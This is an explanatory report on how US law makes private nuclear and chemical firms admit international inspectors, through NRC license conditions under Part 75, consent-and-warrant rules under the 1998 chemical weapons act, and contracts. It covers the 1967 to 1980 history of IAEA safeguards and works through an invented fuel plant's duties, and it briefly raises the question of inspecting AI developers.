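# National license conditions that oblige private firms to admit international inspectors

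## Why a treaty needs national law before inspectors can enter a private site

Some arms control treaties allow international inspectors to check what goes on inside factories, laboratories and power plants. Many of these sites belong to private companies, which do not sign treaties, so each state that signs one must use its own law to make companies admit inspectors. In the United States, nuclear companies must admit them as a condition of their licenses, while chemical companies may refuse them until the government obtains a warrant from a judge.

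The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because there are proposals for an international inspectorate to check how developers build and use advanced AI systems, and the main developers are private companies.

When an inspector from an international organization arrives at a privately owned plant, the guard may ask which law requires him to let her in, even if her credentials are valid and the national government knows she is coming. The treaty is at best a partial answer, because it is a promise between governments and the company that owns the plant is not a party to it.

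### What the state owes, and to whom

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power and research into weapons. Its accounting, monitoring and inspection measures are called safeguards. Much of this work is based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no such duty but voluntarily accepted safeguards in a separate agreement with the IAEA that entered into force on December 9, 1980.

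*Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, published by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, places every duty of access on the government. In Article 1 the United States "undertakes to permit" the IAEA to apply safeguards, and Article 9 requires it to take the steps inspectors need to do their work effectively. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds a breach, it has no claim against the utility that owns the reactor. It calls on the United States to remedy the breach and, if that fails, can report the matter and take the other measures that the IAEA's statute allows.

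Chemical weapons treaty law has the same structure. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, opened for signature on January 13, 1993 and entered into force on April 29, 1997, according to NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*. Its member states belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose Technical Secretariat sends the inspectors. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so inspections extend well beyond military sites. The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in Schedules 1, 2 and 3, and declared sites that handle them are subject to regular inspections, known as routine inspections. A member state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which can take place at an undeclared site.

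The Convention's obligations and remedies apply to states, not to the owner of a chemical plant. Article VI says that "each State Party shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities", and Article VII requires each state to adopt the measures it needs to carry out its obligations, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". If there is a problem, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can ask the government to correct it within a set time, inform the other member states, or make recommendations to the full conference of members. In grave and urgent cases, the Council takes the matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

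Even the choice of inspectors is a matter between the organization and the government. Under the Convention's verification rules, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Technical Secretariat sends each state the names of its proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days to reply in writing with the names it accepts. The IAEA likewise needs the United States' consent to designate an inspector to work there. Our inspector's credentials therefore show that the organization and the government have approved her, but not that the company has.

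Whether an American court can order a company to comply with a treaty depends on the treaty. Self-executing treaties become domestic law once the United States ratifies them, while non-self-executing treaties bind nobody inside the country until Congress passes a statute. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as non-self-executing. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Convention creates obligations only for states and gives rise to no enforceable federal law without legislation by Congress. The case did not involve inspections. Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the Convention for spreading toxic chemicals on another woman's car door, mailbox and door knob, and the Court ruled in Bond's favor because it read the statute as not reaching so local a crime.

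That remark was background to the decision, but the wording of the Convention supports it. *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), a guest post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites Article VII, in which each state promises to "adopt the necessary measures". The post reads this as a promise to make law later, not as law in itself. Article 9 of the nuclear safeguards agreement is likewise a promise to take steps, in much the same form.

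Governments largely decide for themselves which steps to take. The OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, calls for national provisions on inspectors' access to facilities and on the duty of operators and staff to support an inspection, but it doesn't prescribe a particular legal instrument for either. The OPCW's guidance on national implementation notes that the measures may be few or extensive, depending on a country's constitution, its existing laws and the size of its chemical industry. It adds that they are all the more important because verification covers private companies as well as government sites. Broadly, a state can pass its duty on in three ways: through a license condition, consent backed by a warrant, or a contract.

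### A license condition

A license is government permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial nuclear reactor or a fuel plant. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to regulate civilian nuclear power and materials. A company that holds a license, called a licensee, must meet the duties attached to it to keep operating lawfully.

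The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes international inspection duties on companies through regulations and license amendments. A regulation is a general rule that an agency makes under powers from Congress, and it binds everyone in the class it covers. A license amendment changes the terms of one company's license. The general duty is in Part 75 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), while amendments fit the details to a particular plant, such as the areas within which the company must account for its material. A licensee can object to an amendment, which starts a procedure and may delay the change, but the NRC can then impose it by order.

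Under this method the licensee owes the duty to the NRC. The IAEA notifies the State Department of an inspection, the NRC passes the notice on to the company in writing, and the company must then let the inspectors carry out the inspection that the NRC has approved. The company is therefore already under this duty when the inspectors arrive. If our guard works at a nuclear plant, he can follow the NRC's rules without having to interpret the treaty. He must recognize anyone who carries IAEA credentials and whom the NRC has authorized for those dates. If the NRC has not confirmed the credentials, he must keep the visitor out, and the company has one hour to telephone the NRC about them.

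A company that refuses to admit inspectors is in breach of federal regulations. The NRC can go to court for an injunction or a civil penalty, issue its own orders, and modify, suspend or revoke the license. Willful refusal can also be a crime, except where the duty comes from the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. For a company that only runs a reactor, the threat to the license probably matters most, since losing it means shutting down.

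License conditions work only within the scope of the licensing system. Some US states license certain nuclear materials themselves, by agreement with the NRC. Under Part 75, the NRC can take enforcement action against companies with these state licenses, but it cannot suspend or revoke a license it did not grant. A business that needs no license cannot lose one, and the United States has no agency that licenses ordinary chemical plants in the way the NRC licenses reactors.

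### Consent, and a warrant if the owner refuses

Congress chose a different method for chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The inspection rules, now in title 22 of the U.S. Code, require the government to ask the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent before any inspection. That person may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". So when an inspector arrives at a chemical plant, the law may not yet require the guard to open the gate, and his employer can lawfully send the inspector away.

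The government's next step is to seek a warrant, a judge's order authorizing a search. The proceedings are normally *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears the government without the company present. Once the judge issues the warrant, the company owes a duty to the US government under an American court order. Anyone who then willfully refuses entry, or who disrupts or delays the inspection, acts unlawfully. The duty therefore arises later than it does for a nuclear licensee. The company faces no penalty for a first refusal, which delays the government and leaves it with the work of satisfying a judge.

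How much work depends on the kind of warrant. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause, which roughly means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that a violation has occurred or is under way. The government must support its application by oath or affirmation and describe the place and the things it wants to search or seize. An administrative warrant is for regulatory inspections, where the authorities often have no suspicion of anyone in particular. The judge looks instead at whether they chose the site under a neutral plan, so that the owner has some protection against officials who pick targets out of spite or on a hunch. (The distinction comes from case law on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches.)

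The 1998 act uses both kinds of warrant. When an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the Convention is in force for the United States, that the plant has to report data and is subject to routine inspection, and that the Technical Secretariat selected it by the Convention's procedures. For a plant that handles Schedule 3 chemicals, the selection is random, for instance by software that weighs the geographical spread of inspections and what the Secretariat knows about each site. The government does not have to allege that the company did anything wrong. If the affidavit covers the required points, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant and so has little room to refuse.

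A challenge inspection is harder because the act requires a criminal search warrant. The government must give the judge the requesting state's reasons for suspicion and any other evidence of a violation, which together must amount to probable cause. The Convention sets no such standard for the request itself. Under the verification annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the requesting state must describe its concern about possible non-compliance and supply the information behind it. The inspected state must then provide access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after the team arrives at the point of entry. A request could therefore meet the Convention's requirements but contain too little evidence for an American judge to issue a warrant.

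In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has on property rights or on searches and seizures. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means, and it may not use its constitution to hide violations. A company can therefore lawfully refuse entry while its government still owes the other member states an explanation.

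Australia, like the United States, has judicial warrants for international inspectors. Its chemical weapons legislation (Australian Government, 2014) has a division on warrants that covers both international compliance inspections and challenge inspections.

### Access by contract

A government can also leave its law as it is and rely on the company's promise. The company signs a contract with the inspecting body, or with its own government, to admit inspectors on stated terms. Its duty comes from the contract and is owed to the other party. The contract sets when the company must admit inspectors, perhaps on a schedule or after a certain number of days' notice. If the company turns them away, it breaches the contract. The other party can claim damages or withdraw whatever it gave in exchange, and a court may in some cases order the company to let the inspectors in. The refusal is not a crime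 and does not put a license at risk unless a separate law applies.

A contract commits a company in advance to admitting inspectors, whereas a chemical company that consents under the 1998 act agrees to only one inspection and can refuse the next. A contract also needs no new statute, so it can be in place quickly, and it can cover businesses that no agency licenses.

In the US nuclear system, neither the safeguards agreement with the IAEA nor the facility attachment, which sets the safeguards arrangements for a single plant, is a contract with the licensee. The NRC has described the agreement as voluntary, which is true of the United States but not of a company whose plant the IAEA selects. The United States and the IAEA negotiate the facility attachment. The licensee gets a reasonable opportunity to help draft it and to comment before the government agrees, but the terms are binding because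 the NRC writes them into the license.

Contracts cannot guarantee inspectors access to every site, because a company with something to hide has good reason not to sign, or to sign only on terms that keep inspectors away from the part of the site that matters. A government that has promised by treaty to admit inspectors to every site of a certain kind must also admit them to the sites of owners who declined. If it relied only on contracts, it would have no lawful way to do so.

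## 1967 to 1980: IAEA inspection is written into US nuclear licenses

American nuclear companies have to admit IAEA inspectors because of a promise President Lyndon Johnson made to other governments in 1967. The draft NPT, then under negotiation, required only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected, largely for commercial reasons, according to the history that the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation published with the safeguards agreement. They worried that inspections might keep plants from running efficiently and that inspectors who saw equipment and records might give away trade secrets, while competitors in the United States would face neither risk. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

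On December 2, 1967, Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan both publicly stressed how much the offers mattered to them, and the Bureau credits the offers with helping to win over the main industrialized states.

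The offer was meant to show Japanese and German companies that safeguards would not put them at a disadvantage, so American companies had to carry the same burden. If American companies had been free to decline inspection, those most worried about their secrets would probably have done so, and foreign companies would still have had grounds to complain. The offer was not a check on American weapons. The NPT lets the United States keep nuclear arms, and the later agreement lets it remove a plant from the list of eligible sites or move material to a place that inspectors cannot visit.

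### From the offer to a treaty

Full safeguards at every facility covered by the offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. A committee of nearly 50 governments was working out the terms of safeguards agreements at the time, and a group led by Australia proposed a cheaper arrangement there. The IAEA would fully inspect only plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. Foreign companies had the most reason to care about equal treatment at these plants.

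Australia and others also wanted the remaining plants to share the burden, but the IAEA feared that reports from all of them would overwhelm its staff. A protocol to the agreement resolved this by creating a second category of plants with lighter obligations. A plant that the IAEA selects under the protocol submits design information, lets inspectors verify it on site, keeps accounting records and sends in reports. Only plants selected under the main text receive routine inspections.

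The United States alone decides which plants are eligible, and the IAEA alone chooses among them, although it must take into account the US government's duty not to discriminate between American firms in similar positions. Article 3 also requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures at these plants as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. That clause was essential to the bargain with Japan and the Europeans, and it left the NRC little room to offer American companies easier terms.

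The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the agreement in September 1976, and the United States and the IAEA signed it on November 18, 1977. It reached the Senate on February 9, 1978. The Committee on Foreign Relations held hearings on June 22 and December 11, 1979, and the full Senate consented unanimously on July 2, 1980. The Senate attached understandings, including a request for a formal mechanism to coordinate the federal agencies involved. When the agreement took effect that December, the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible facilities.

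### Existing powers, new duties

The NRC could start on rules for companies before the Senate had voted, because it already had the legal powers it needed. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1980), rests mainly on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Sections 103 and 104 of the act cover licenses for commercial and research facilities, such as reactors. Section 122 tells the Commission to give maximum effect to the policies in international arrangements. Section 161 supplies the working powers: paragraph b lets the Commission make rules and issue orders on the possession and use of nuclear material, and paragraph o lets it require records, reports and inspections of licensed activities. (The NRC also cited sections 53 and 63, on licenses for the material itself.)

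Congress therefore did not have to pass a separate statute on access for IAEA inspectors. The NRC's staff said the agreement would be "the law of the land" once in force, but they didn't rely on it alone to bind companies. In June 1980 three NRC office directors, Minogue, Shea and Dircks, told the commissioners in *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards Requirements for NRC Licensees* that final rules had to be in place by the day the agreement took effect.

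The rules took two years and two drafts. The first draft, dated May 25, 1978, contained the four basic duties: to submit information about the plant, follow prescribed accounting procedures, submit reports and permit IAEA inspections. Nineteen organizations commented, including utilities, fuel manufacturers and three universities. When the NRC reopened the comment period that November, two new organizations commented and Carolina Power & Light commented again. The NRC published a revised draft on July 17, 1979, and received comments from the Texas Department of Health and seven licensees: Exxon Nuclear, Westinghouse, Allied Chemical, Commonwealth Edison, Carolina Power & Light and two General Electric (GE) sites, which commented separately.

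Exxon wanted another chance to comment after the Senate had acted, even if only on an interim rule. The NRC staff replied that the issues had already been fully argued and that delay would harm American foreign policy. The commissioners took up the rule on July 11, 1980, nine days after the Senate vote. The transcript of that meeting, the NRC's *Affirmation Session 80-33* (1980), is two pages long. The NRC published the rule as Part 75 on July 31, the day the President ratified the agreement, and timed it to take effect when the agreement did.

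### What the companies won

The NRC made concessions on paperwork and on what happens before an inspection, but almost never one that a company could have used to delay or stop inspectors.

The companies cared most about the facility attachment. Under the 1979 draft, a licensee would only be consulted on it, and only if the licensee asked. Westinghouse had heard from foreign governments that attachments were hard to change once they were in use, and it wanted to be an equal partner in the negotiations. It worried about its fuel plant in Columbia, where the IAEA's model attachment seemed to call for several material balance areas. A material balance area is a zone for which the operator measures all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, so that any loss shows up in the accounts. Westinghouse thought one was enough for a plant under a single roof, and that more would add paperwork for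 little gain.

The final rule gave every licensee a say in its own attachment without having to ask, though Westinghouse did not become an equal partner. The NRC also promised to explain, on request, any decision that went against a licensee's views.

Exxon wanted a way to dispute the NRC's demands without putting its license at risk. The NRC declined to create a special procedure, but it agreed to put the terms of an attachment into a license amendment. A licensee that rejects an amendment has a right to a hearing before the change takes effect, unless the Commission finds that public health, safety or interest requires the change immediately. The company can thus contest the terms before it has broken any rule.

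Exxon pointed out that the draft had left out a provision of the agreement that helps protect trade secrets. It allows a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, such as a new way of enriching uranium. Inspectors can check the accounts by measuring what enters and leaves the area, without seeing the process. The final rule explicitly allows licensees to propose such an area, although the NRC expected to agree only in exceptional cases.

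Exxon also persuaded the NRC to distinguish between types of inspection. The Commission had argued that it need not, because a licensee's duties were the same for every type. Exxon answered that the agreement let inspectors go to different places depending on the type, and that without the distinction a company would have no basis for refusing them access to the whole plant during a routine inspection. The NRC reread the agreement, found that Exxon was right and rewrote the section.

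Other changes to the draft reduced the work for companies. The draft would have made them adopt new accounting procedures within ten days, before their attachments were complete. GE's site in Wilmington, North Carolina, called this "completely unreasonable and unworkable", and the NRC let companies keep their existing procedures until the attachments were complete. Both GE sites also objected that the draft seemed to require a full analysis of every isotope in a batch of uranium, when many plants measured only uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for safeguards. The final rule requires more than the uranium-235 measurement only where the license does.

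### What the NRC refused

Exxon proposed that when a company and the inspectors disagreed during an inspection, the disputed part should wait until an NRC office director had heard both sides and decided. Minogue and colleagues rejected this because the same procedure could keep the IAEA from doing its job if non-nuclear-weapon states adopted it. The United States could hardly object to foreign operators halting inspections if it let its own companies do so.

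The NRC also refused to confine inspections to normal working hours. It accepted that limit for visits to verify design information, but said that safeguards could not be effective if inspectors could not enter outside those hours. The staff doubted that this would inconvenience companies much.

Both GE sites wanted 30 days' notice of verification visits so that their experts could be present, and Exxon asked for a week. The NRC kept its minimum of three days, because the IAEA's arrangements with the United States gave the government only one week's notice. The three days would run from when the company learned of the visit, and a company whose key staff were away could call the NRC at once. It could not turn the inspectors away on the grounds that the NRC had been slow to pass on the notice.

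Exxon, Westinghouse and Allied Chemical wanted an NRC employee to accompany the IAEA's inspectors. The NRC agreed to send one where feasible, unless the licensee waived this. Exxon also asked for the right to exclude any IAEA inspector who came without one. The NRC refused because a shortage of its own staff could then have put the United States in breach of the agreement.

Exxon also asked the NRC to urge the IAEA not to select experimental plants, and it wanted a right to refuse IAEA equipment that was unsafe, exposed protected secrets, put the company at a disadvantage to American competitors or threatened the quality of its product. The NRC replied that the agreement covered research facilities, except some that use very little material, and that it had no reason to press the IAEA on its choices. It would consider the points about equipment when it negotiated each attachment, but it would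 not grant a right of refusal.

Companies also raised concerns about cost. Allied Chemical argued that if American safeguards cost more than those on similar foreign plants, the federal government should pay the difference. Under the agreement, the IAEA repays a company for extra measurements and samples that an inspector requests, and for extraordinary expenses that the agency has accepted in advance. Exxon wanted the NRC to guarantee these payments and, if it lacked the authority, to ask Congress for it. The NRC staff said that a rulemaking could not settle such policy questions. Companies did not have to pay NRC fees for work done solely to carry out the agreement.

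### Why the details went into licenses

The NRC could not put every requirement into one general rule, partly because the facility attachments did not yet exist when it wrote Part 75. The IAEA still had to choose its first plants and negotiate terms for each. Plants also differ a great deal. For example, the amount of material a company can lose before it must file a special report depends on how much material passes through the plant and what kind of work the plant does.

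Exxon worried about leaving so much to individual negotiations. It wanted the rule to specify when safeguards on waste could end, arguing that only a published standard would assure companies of equal treatment. The staff replied that waste accounted for only two of some 32 codes for changes in a plant's inventory, and that many codes were site-specific. They promised to treat companies uniformly, allowing for differences between plants, but did not write the standard.

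The 1979 draft relied on certain written communications from the NRC to bind the company to its attachment. The final rule uses license amendments instead. These specify, for instance, which plant changes the company must report in advance and what it must do at an inspector's request. The NRC can then enforce these terms like any other license condition.

The NRC had no license to amend for companies licensed by an Agreement State, a state such as Texas that licenses some nuclear materials itself. It instead imposed each condition by order under section 274m of the Atomic Energy Act, which preserves its power to issue orders for the common defense and security even where a state does the licensing. This applied to companies whose state licenses allowed them to hold large amounts of source material, which is unenriched uranium or thorium. The threshold for natural uranium was 10,000 kilograms.

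The Texas Department of Health was unsure how companies that already held such material would learn of their duties, and it seems to have thought they would need a second license from the NRC. It asked the NRC to send them the draft directly. The NRC's staff explained that no second license was needed, but declined to send individual copies. Companies would learn of their duties from the Federal Register and from the NRC's written requests for information about their plants.

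### The cost, and an argument missing from the comments

The NRC had commissioned a cost study from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which surveyed 25 licensees and added its own analysis. *Estimated Incremental Costs for NRC Licensees to Implement the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* put the one-time cost to all eligible licensees at $1.9 million to $7.2 million. Accounting and reporting would then cost the industry $0.5 million to $1.4 million a year, at least three times the $80,000 to $160,000 for inspections. This difference may explain why so many comments dealt with forms and deadlines. The low estimate for inspections depends on the study's assumption that the IAEA would inspect only to a limited extent.

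None of the 1979 comments that Minogue and colleagues list invokes the Fourth Amendment. Exxon came closest. It observed that the NRC's other inspection rules did not cover "foreign nationals not employees of the U.S. Government", but used this to argue for inspections during working hours. It also wanted to refuse equipment that violated the legal rights of the company or its employees, but did not specify which rights.

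The companies that wrote about Part 75 in 1979 did not raise the constitutional argument, although it was available at the time. In a separate rulemaking on resident inspectors, the NRC's own staff stationed at plants, a commenter compared their access to the warrantless search that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* in 1978. The companies may have thought the argument weak for so heavily regulated an industry, or they may have expected more from bargaining over terms. No court had to rule on the constitutional question, so it remained unsettled.

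## What a nuclear licensee must do when the IAEA selects its plant

This section uses an invented company, Tarn Creek Fuel, to explain Part 75 as it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Tarn Creek makes fuel for power reactors. It receives low-enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders, converts it to powder, presses the powder into pellets and loads the pellets into metal rods. It may hold the uranium only because it has an NRC license.

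### How the plant gets on the list

The process starts before Tarn Creek has built anything. According to the NRC web page *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the Commission nominates a future plant for the Eligible Facilities List after the company applies for a license to build it. Federal agencies then assess whether the plant is associated with activities of direct national security significance. If it is not, they add it to the list, and the State Department submits the updated list to Congress. If Congress does not object, the list goes to the IAEA.

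None of these steps requires Tarn Creek's consent. The list includes every plant that the NRC licenses unless the government has excluded it, which the government can do only for national security reasons.

The IAEA does not inspect every plant on the list, and it has selected few American ones. It tends to choose plants that trade internationally, plants where it can improve methods for use in other countries, and plants that the US government has asked it to safeguard for a diplomatic purpose. Tarn Creek sells fuel abroad and has just installed an automated pellet line, so it is a plausible choice on the first two grounds. Before deciding, the IAEA discusses with the US government whether the plant would serve the IAEA's purpose, and it typically receives some preliminary information.

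### The first two months

Suppose the IAEA selects the plant on March 2. The NRC must notify Tarn Creek in writing, and under section 75.7 the notice remains in effect until the NRC withdraws it in writing. The NRC's request for information must identify the provision that the IAEA used. In this example, the IAEA used the main text of the agreement rather than the less demanding protocol, so inspectors will visit the plant.

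The United States must give the IAEA design information on the plant within 45 days, in this case by April 16. Tarn Creek and the NRC work together on the IAEA's Design Information Questionnaire, which covers the plant's purpose and capacity, the layout of important equipment, uranium's route through the buildings, and the procedures for measuring and recording it. The company also supplies a scale map of the site and the health and safety rules that inspectors must observe. It omits classified information from the questionnaire and describes its security rules only if the NRC specifically asks.

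The NRC sets Tarn Creek's own deadline. The 1980 version of the rule in the Federal Register guaranteed licensees at least 45 days, but the current text has no minimum. The company will probably get less than 45 days, because the NRC has to review the answers before April 16. Federal agencies may also have to decide how to send the IAEA anything commercially sensitive.

A second deadline concerns the uranium itself. Tarn Creek must report how much nuclear material it held on the last day of the month in which the NRC asked for the inventory. If the NRC asks in March, the date is March 31. The company may take the figures from its accounting records without a fresh count, and it must send them to the NRC within 20 days, by April 20. The United States has until April 30 to submit the inventory to the IAEA, which leaves the government ten days to deal with any errors. (Selection also obliges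 the company to report on its site under the Additional Protocol, which has access rules of its own.)

Tarn Creek must keep reporting for as long as the plant remains selected. When it ships safeguarded material, it must report the transfer by the close of the next working day. It has ten days to report material it receives. It must also take physical inventories, to establish what is actually in the plant, and report each one within 30 days of starting it.

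These reports rely on simple arithmetic. Suppose Tarn Creek's books open with 100,000 kilograms of uranium. The plant receives 20,000 kilograms, ships 18,000 and measures 50 in its waste, so the books should show 101,950. The physical inventory finds 101,930. The missing 20 kilograms may come from small measurement errors, powder stuck in the equipment or theft. If the company has lost more than the limit in its license, it must telephone the NRC immediately. Much of an IAEA inspector's work is checking whether the scales, samples and records behind such figures are sound.

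### From the facility attachment to the license

The IAEA uses the questionnaire and its own visits to propose a safeguards approach, its plan for checking the plant. The plan may divide the plant into different material balance areas from those Tarn Creek already uses for the NRC's domestic accounting rules. The IAEA and the US government work out the details with the company, including where the inspectors' office and equipment will go.

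Once the approach has passed its tests, the IAEA and the government sign the facility attachment. Under section 75.15, the NRC then amends Tarn Creek's license as necessary to put the attachment into effect. The amendments may restate the attachment's terms or refer to them. They cover the material balance areas, the accounting procedures, the loss limits and the actions the company must take when an inspector asks.

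The license conditions also list the kinds of plant modification that the company must report in advance. In 1980, licensees had to report such a modification at least 70 days before they expected to complete it. They now have to report it at least 180 days before they start, unless the NRC approves a shorter period in an emergency or other unforeseen situation. If Tarn Creek's license lists changes to the pellet line, its engineers must settle their plans half a year before work begins.

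Suppose the attachment divides the plant into three material balance areas. Tarn Creek thinks one is enough and refuses to agree to the amendment. The NRC then imposes the change by order, which takes longer than an agreed amendment but does not require the company's consent. Tarn Creek may persuade the Commission to alter the terms at a hearing, but if it fails, the three areas become part of its license.

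The company's duty to admit inspectors comes from section 75.8 of the regulations, not from the amendment, and it already binds Tarn Creek during the dispute over material balance areas. The company can contest how the IAEA will divide up its plant, but it has no procedure for contesting whether inspectors may enter. It also doesn't gain much by slowing down the negotiations over the attachment, because until the IAEA and the government sign it, inspectors visit under temporary arrangements that let them see more of the plant.

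Admitting IAEA inspectors is a duty of the license. If it were voluntary, a company could set conditions or change its mind. Tarn Creek needs a license to hold uranium, and that license comes with the NRC's regulations and orders, including those the company opposed.

### Ad hoc, routine and special inspections

Part 75 distinguishes three types of inspection under the original safeguards agreement. The type of inspection determines where the inspectors may go.

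| Type | Purpose | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the design information and first inventory, later changes, and certain exports and imports | Any place where the inventory report or an earlier inspection indicates that safeguarded material may be present; for exports and imports, any place where the material may be |
| Routine | To check the material, the plant's design and its records once the attachment is in force | The strategic points that the attachment specifies, and the records |
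| Special | To follow up an IAEA request for further access | The places above, and any others where the NRC finds access necessary |

The first inspections at Tarn Creek are ad hoc. The IAEA does not yet have agreed measurement points, so its inspectors go wherever the company's report or their own findings indicate there is uranium. Ad hoc inspections can also happen later, when Tarn Creek exports fuel. If it plans to send more than a threshold amount to a non-nuclear-weapon state, it must notify the NRC in writing at least 20 days before it prepares the shipment. This gives the inspectors time to check the fuel before it leaves.

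Routine inspections begin once the attachment is in force. They focus on strategic points, such as the scale that weighs incoming cylinders or the store for finished rods. If an inspector on a routine visit asks to walk through the research laboratory, the request may go beyond what the attachment allows, and Tarn Creek can raise it with the NRC. Knowing which type of inspection it faces protects Tarn Creek here, and Exxon's objection to the 1979 draft was that companies need to know this.

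In a special inspection, the IAEA can request access to places beyond those in the attachment. The NRC decides, in coordination with other federal agencies, whether that access is necessary. If the NRC agrees that it is, Tarn Creek must provide it.

### What the inspectors may do inside

Section 75.8 contains one list of things that the company must permit and another of things that it must do when an inspector asks. Under paragraph (e), IAEA inspectors may:

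- examine the plant's accounting and operating records;
- watch the company measure nuclear material, to see whether the measurements are representative;
- check that instruments work and that the company has calibrated them properly;
- watch the company take and analyze samples, and obtain duplicates;
- arrange to use their own equipment for measurement and surveillance;
- take other measures that the IAEA requests and the NRC approves.

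An inspector who reads in the company's records that a cylinder contained 1,500 kilograms of uranium can watch the company weigh a similar cylinder and test the scale. The IAEA can then analyze a duplicate sample in its own laboratory. To hide a loss, the company would have to falsify the records, the weighing, the scale test and the sample consistently.

Paragraph (f) requires Tarn Creek to ship samples to the address that the inspector gives. The company must also enable the IAEA to install instruments and to attach seals that show whether a container has been opened between visits. If an inspector asks, it must take extra measurements and samples, and analyze standard samples that the IAEA provides to test the company's laboratory. Tarn Creek has to help with equipment, seals and measurements only if the safeguards agreement contemplates the action and the approach approved by the United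 States and the IAEA includes it.

Under paragraph (j), nothing in the section requires or authorizes the company to violate its license or an NRC regulation or order. If an inspector asked Tarn Creek to put two containers closer together than its safety limits allow, the company would have to decline.

The 1979 draft had a separate section on breaking IAEA seals, but the NRC deleted it from the final rule. The agreement had no directly equivalent provision, and some companies feared that the section would interfere with operations. The NRC left the matter to each facility attachment, so Tarn Creek should use its attachment to settle what happens if it urgently needs to open a sealed container.

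### The NRC controls the gate

The IAEA's inspection notice lists the inspectors' names and reaches Tarn Creek through the State Department and the NRC. The current rule requires the NRC to pass the notice on as soon as possible, but no longer guarantees three days' warning of visits to verify design information.

Section 75.8 limits the company's duty to an "NRC-approved inspection". The guard must keep out any visitor whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed. eCFR's *IAEA inspections* (2026), current to July 15, requires the NRC to assign an employee to accompany the inspectors "at all times". Tarn Creek may also send its own people, as long as they do not delay or impede the inspectors.

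The visit begins with a meeting where the inspectors explain what they want to do and the company describes the current state of the plant. NRC staff oversee the visit, while Tarn Creek provides security and safety escorts and produces the records. The visit typically ends with a meeting to review it.

The NRC's control was looser in 1980, when inspectors could come without an escort. A licensee had to recognize an inspector with IAEA credentials who came with an NRC employee or had done so within the previous two years. If an inspector came alone, the NRC had to have confirmed the credentials in writing, but the confirmation could cover either a single visit or a set term. The licensee then had to let the inspector in.

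The current section dates from the December 2008 rewrite of Part 75 and was amended in May 2018. It gives companies the constant escort that Exxon and others wanted in 1979, but not the right to refuse an inspector who arrives without one. The text is unclear about what a guard should do if an NRC-authorized inspector arrives before the escort. The guard should probably call the NRC, since he has no express right to turn the inspector away and the rule warns against delay.

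The license condition lets the national regulator, rather than the company or the IAEA, decide whether to admit inspectors. If the NRC refused to approve an inspection, Part 75 would not require Tarn Creek to allow it, and the guard would have to keep out any inspector whom the NRC had not confirmed. The United States might then be in breach of its agreement, and the IAEA would have to take that up with the government. A license condition can stop a company from obstructing inspectors, but it is much less effective against obstruction by the government.

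### Secrets, exemptions and costs

If Tarn Creek is worried that a competitor will learn how its new pellet line works, it can ask the NRC under section 75.13 not to send the IAEA a particularly sensitive document that it normally keeps confidential. It must make the request when it submits the document, identify the sensitive part and give full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's own duty to protect commercial secrets.

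Even if the NRC agrees not to send a document to the IAEA, inspectors can usually still read it. The NRC keeps the document where the IAEA can readily examine it, which lowers the risk of a copy going astray. The NRC may withhold information altogether only where the safeguards agreements allow it.

A company that wants the NRC to keep a document from the IAEA must refer specifically to section 75.13, even if it has already asked the NRC to keep the document from the public. In 1980, the NRC promised to draw attention to this requirement in its forms or covering letters, because a commenter worried that companies would lose the protection by accident. The 1980 rule also gave a company whose request failed a statement of reasons and at least ten days before the NRC sent the information. The current section contains neither provision.

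The national security exclusion is far stronger. Under section 75.2, Part 75 does not apply to a facility or location that the US government has determined to be associated with activities or information of direct national security significance. Tarn Creek cannot claim this exclusion itself, however valuable its secrets. If it took on work for the Navy, the government might decide that all or part of the plant no longer belonged on the list.

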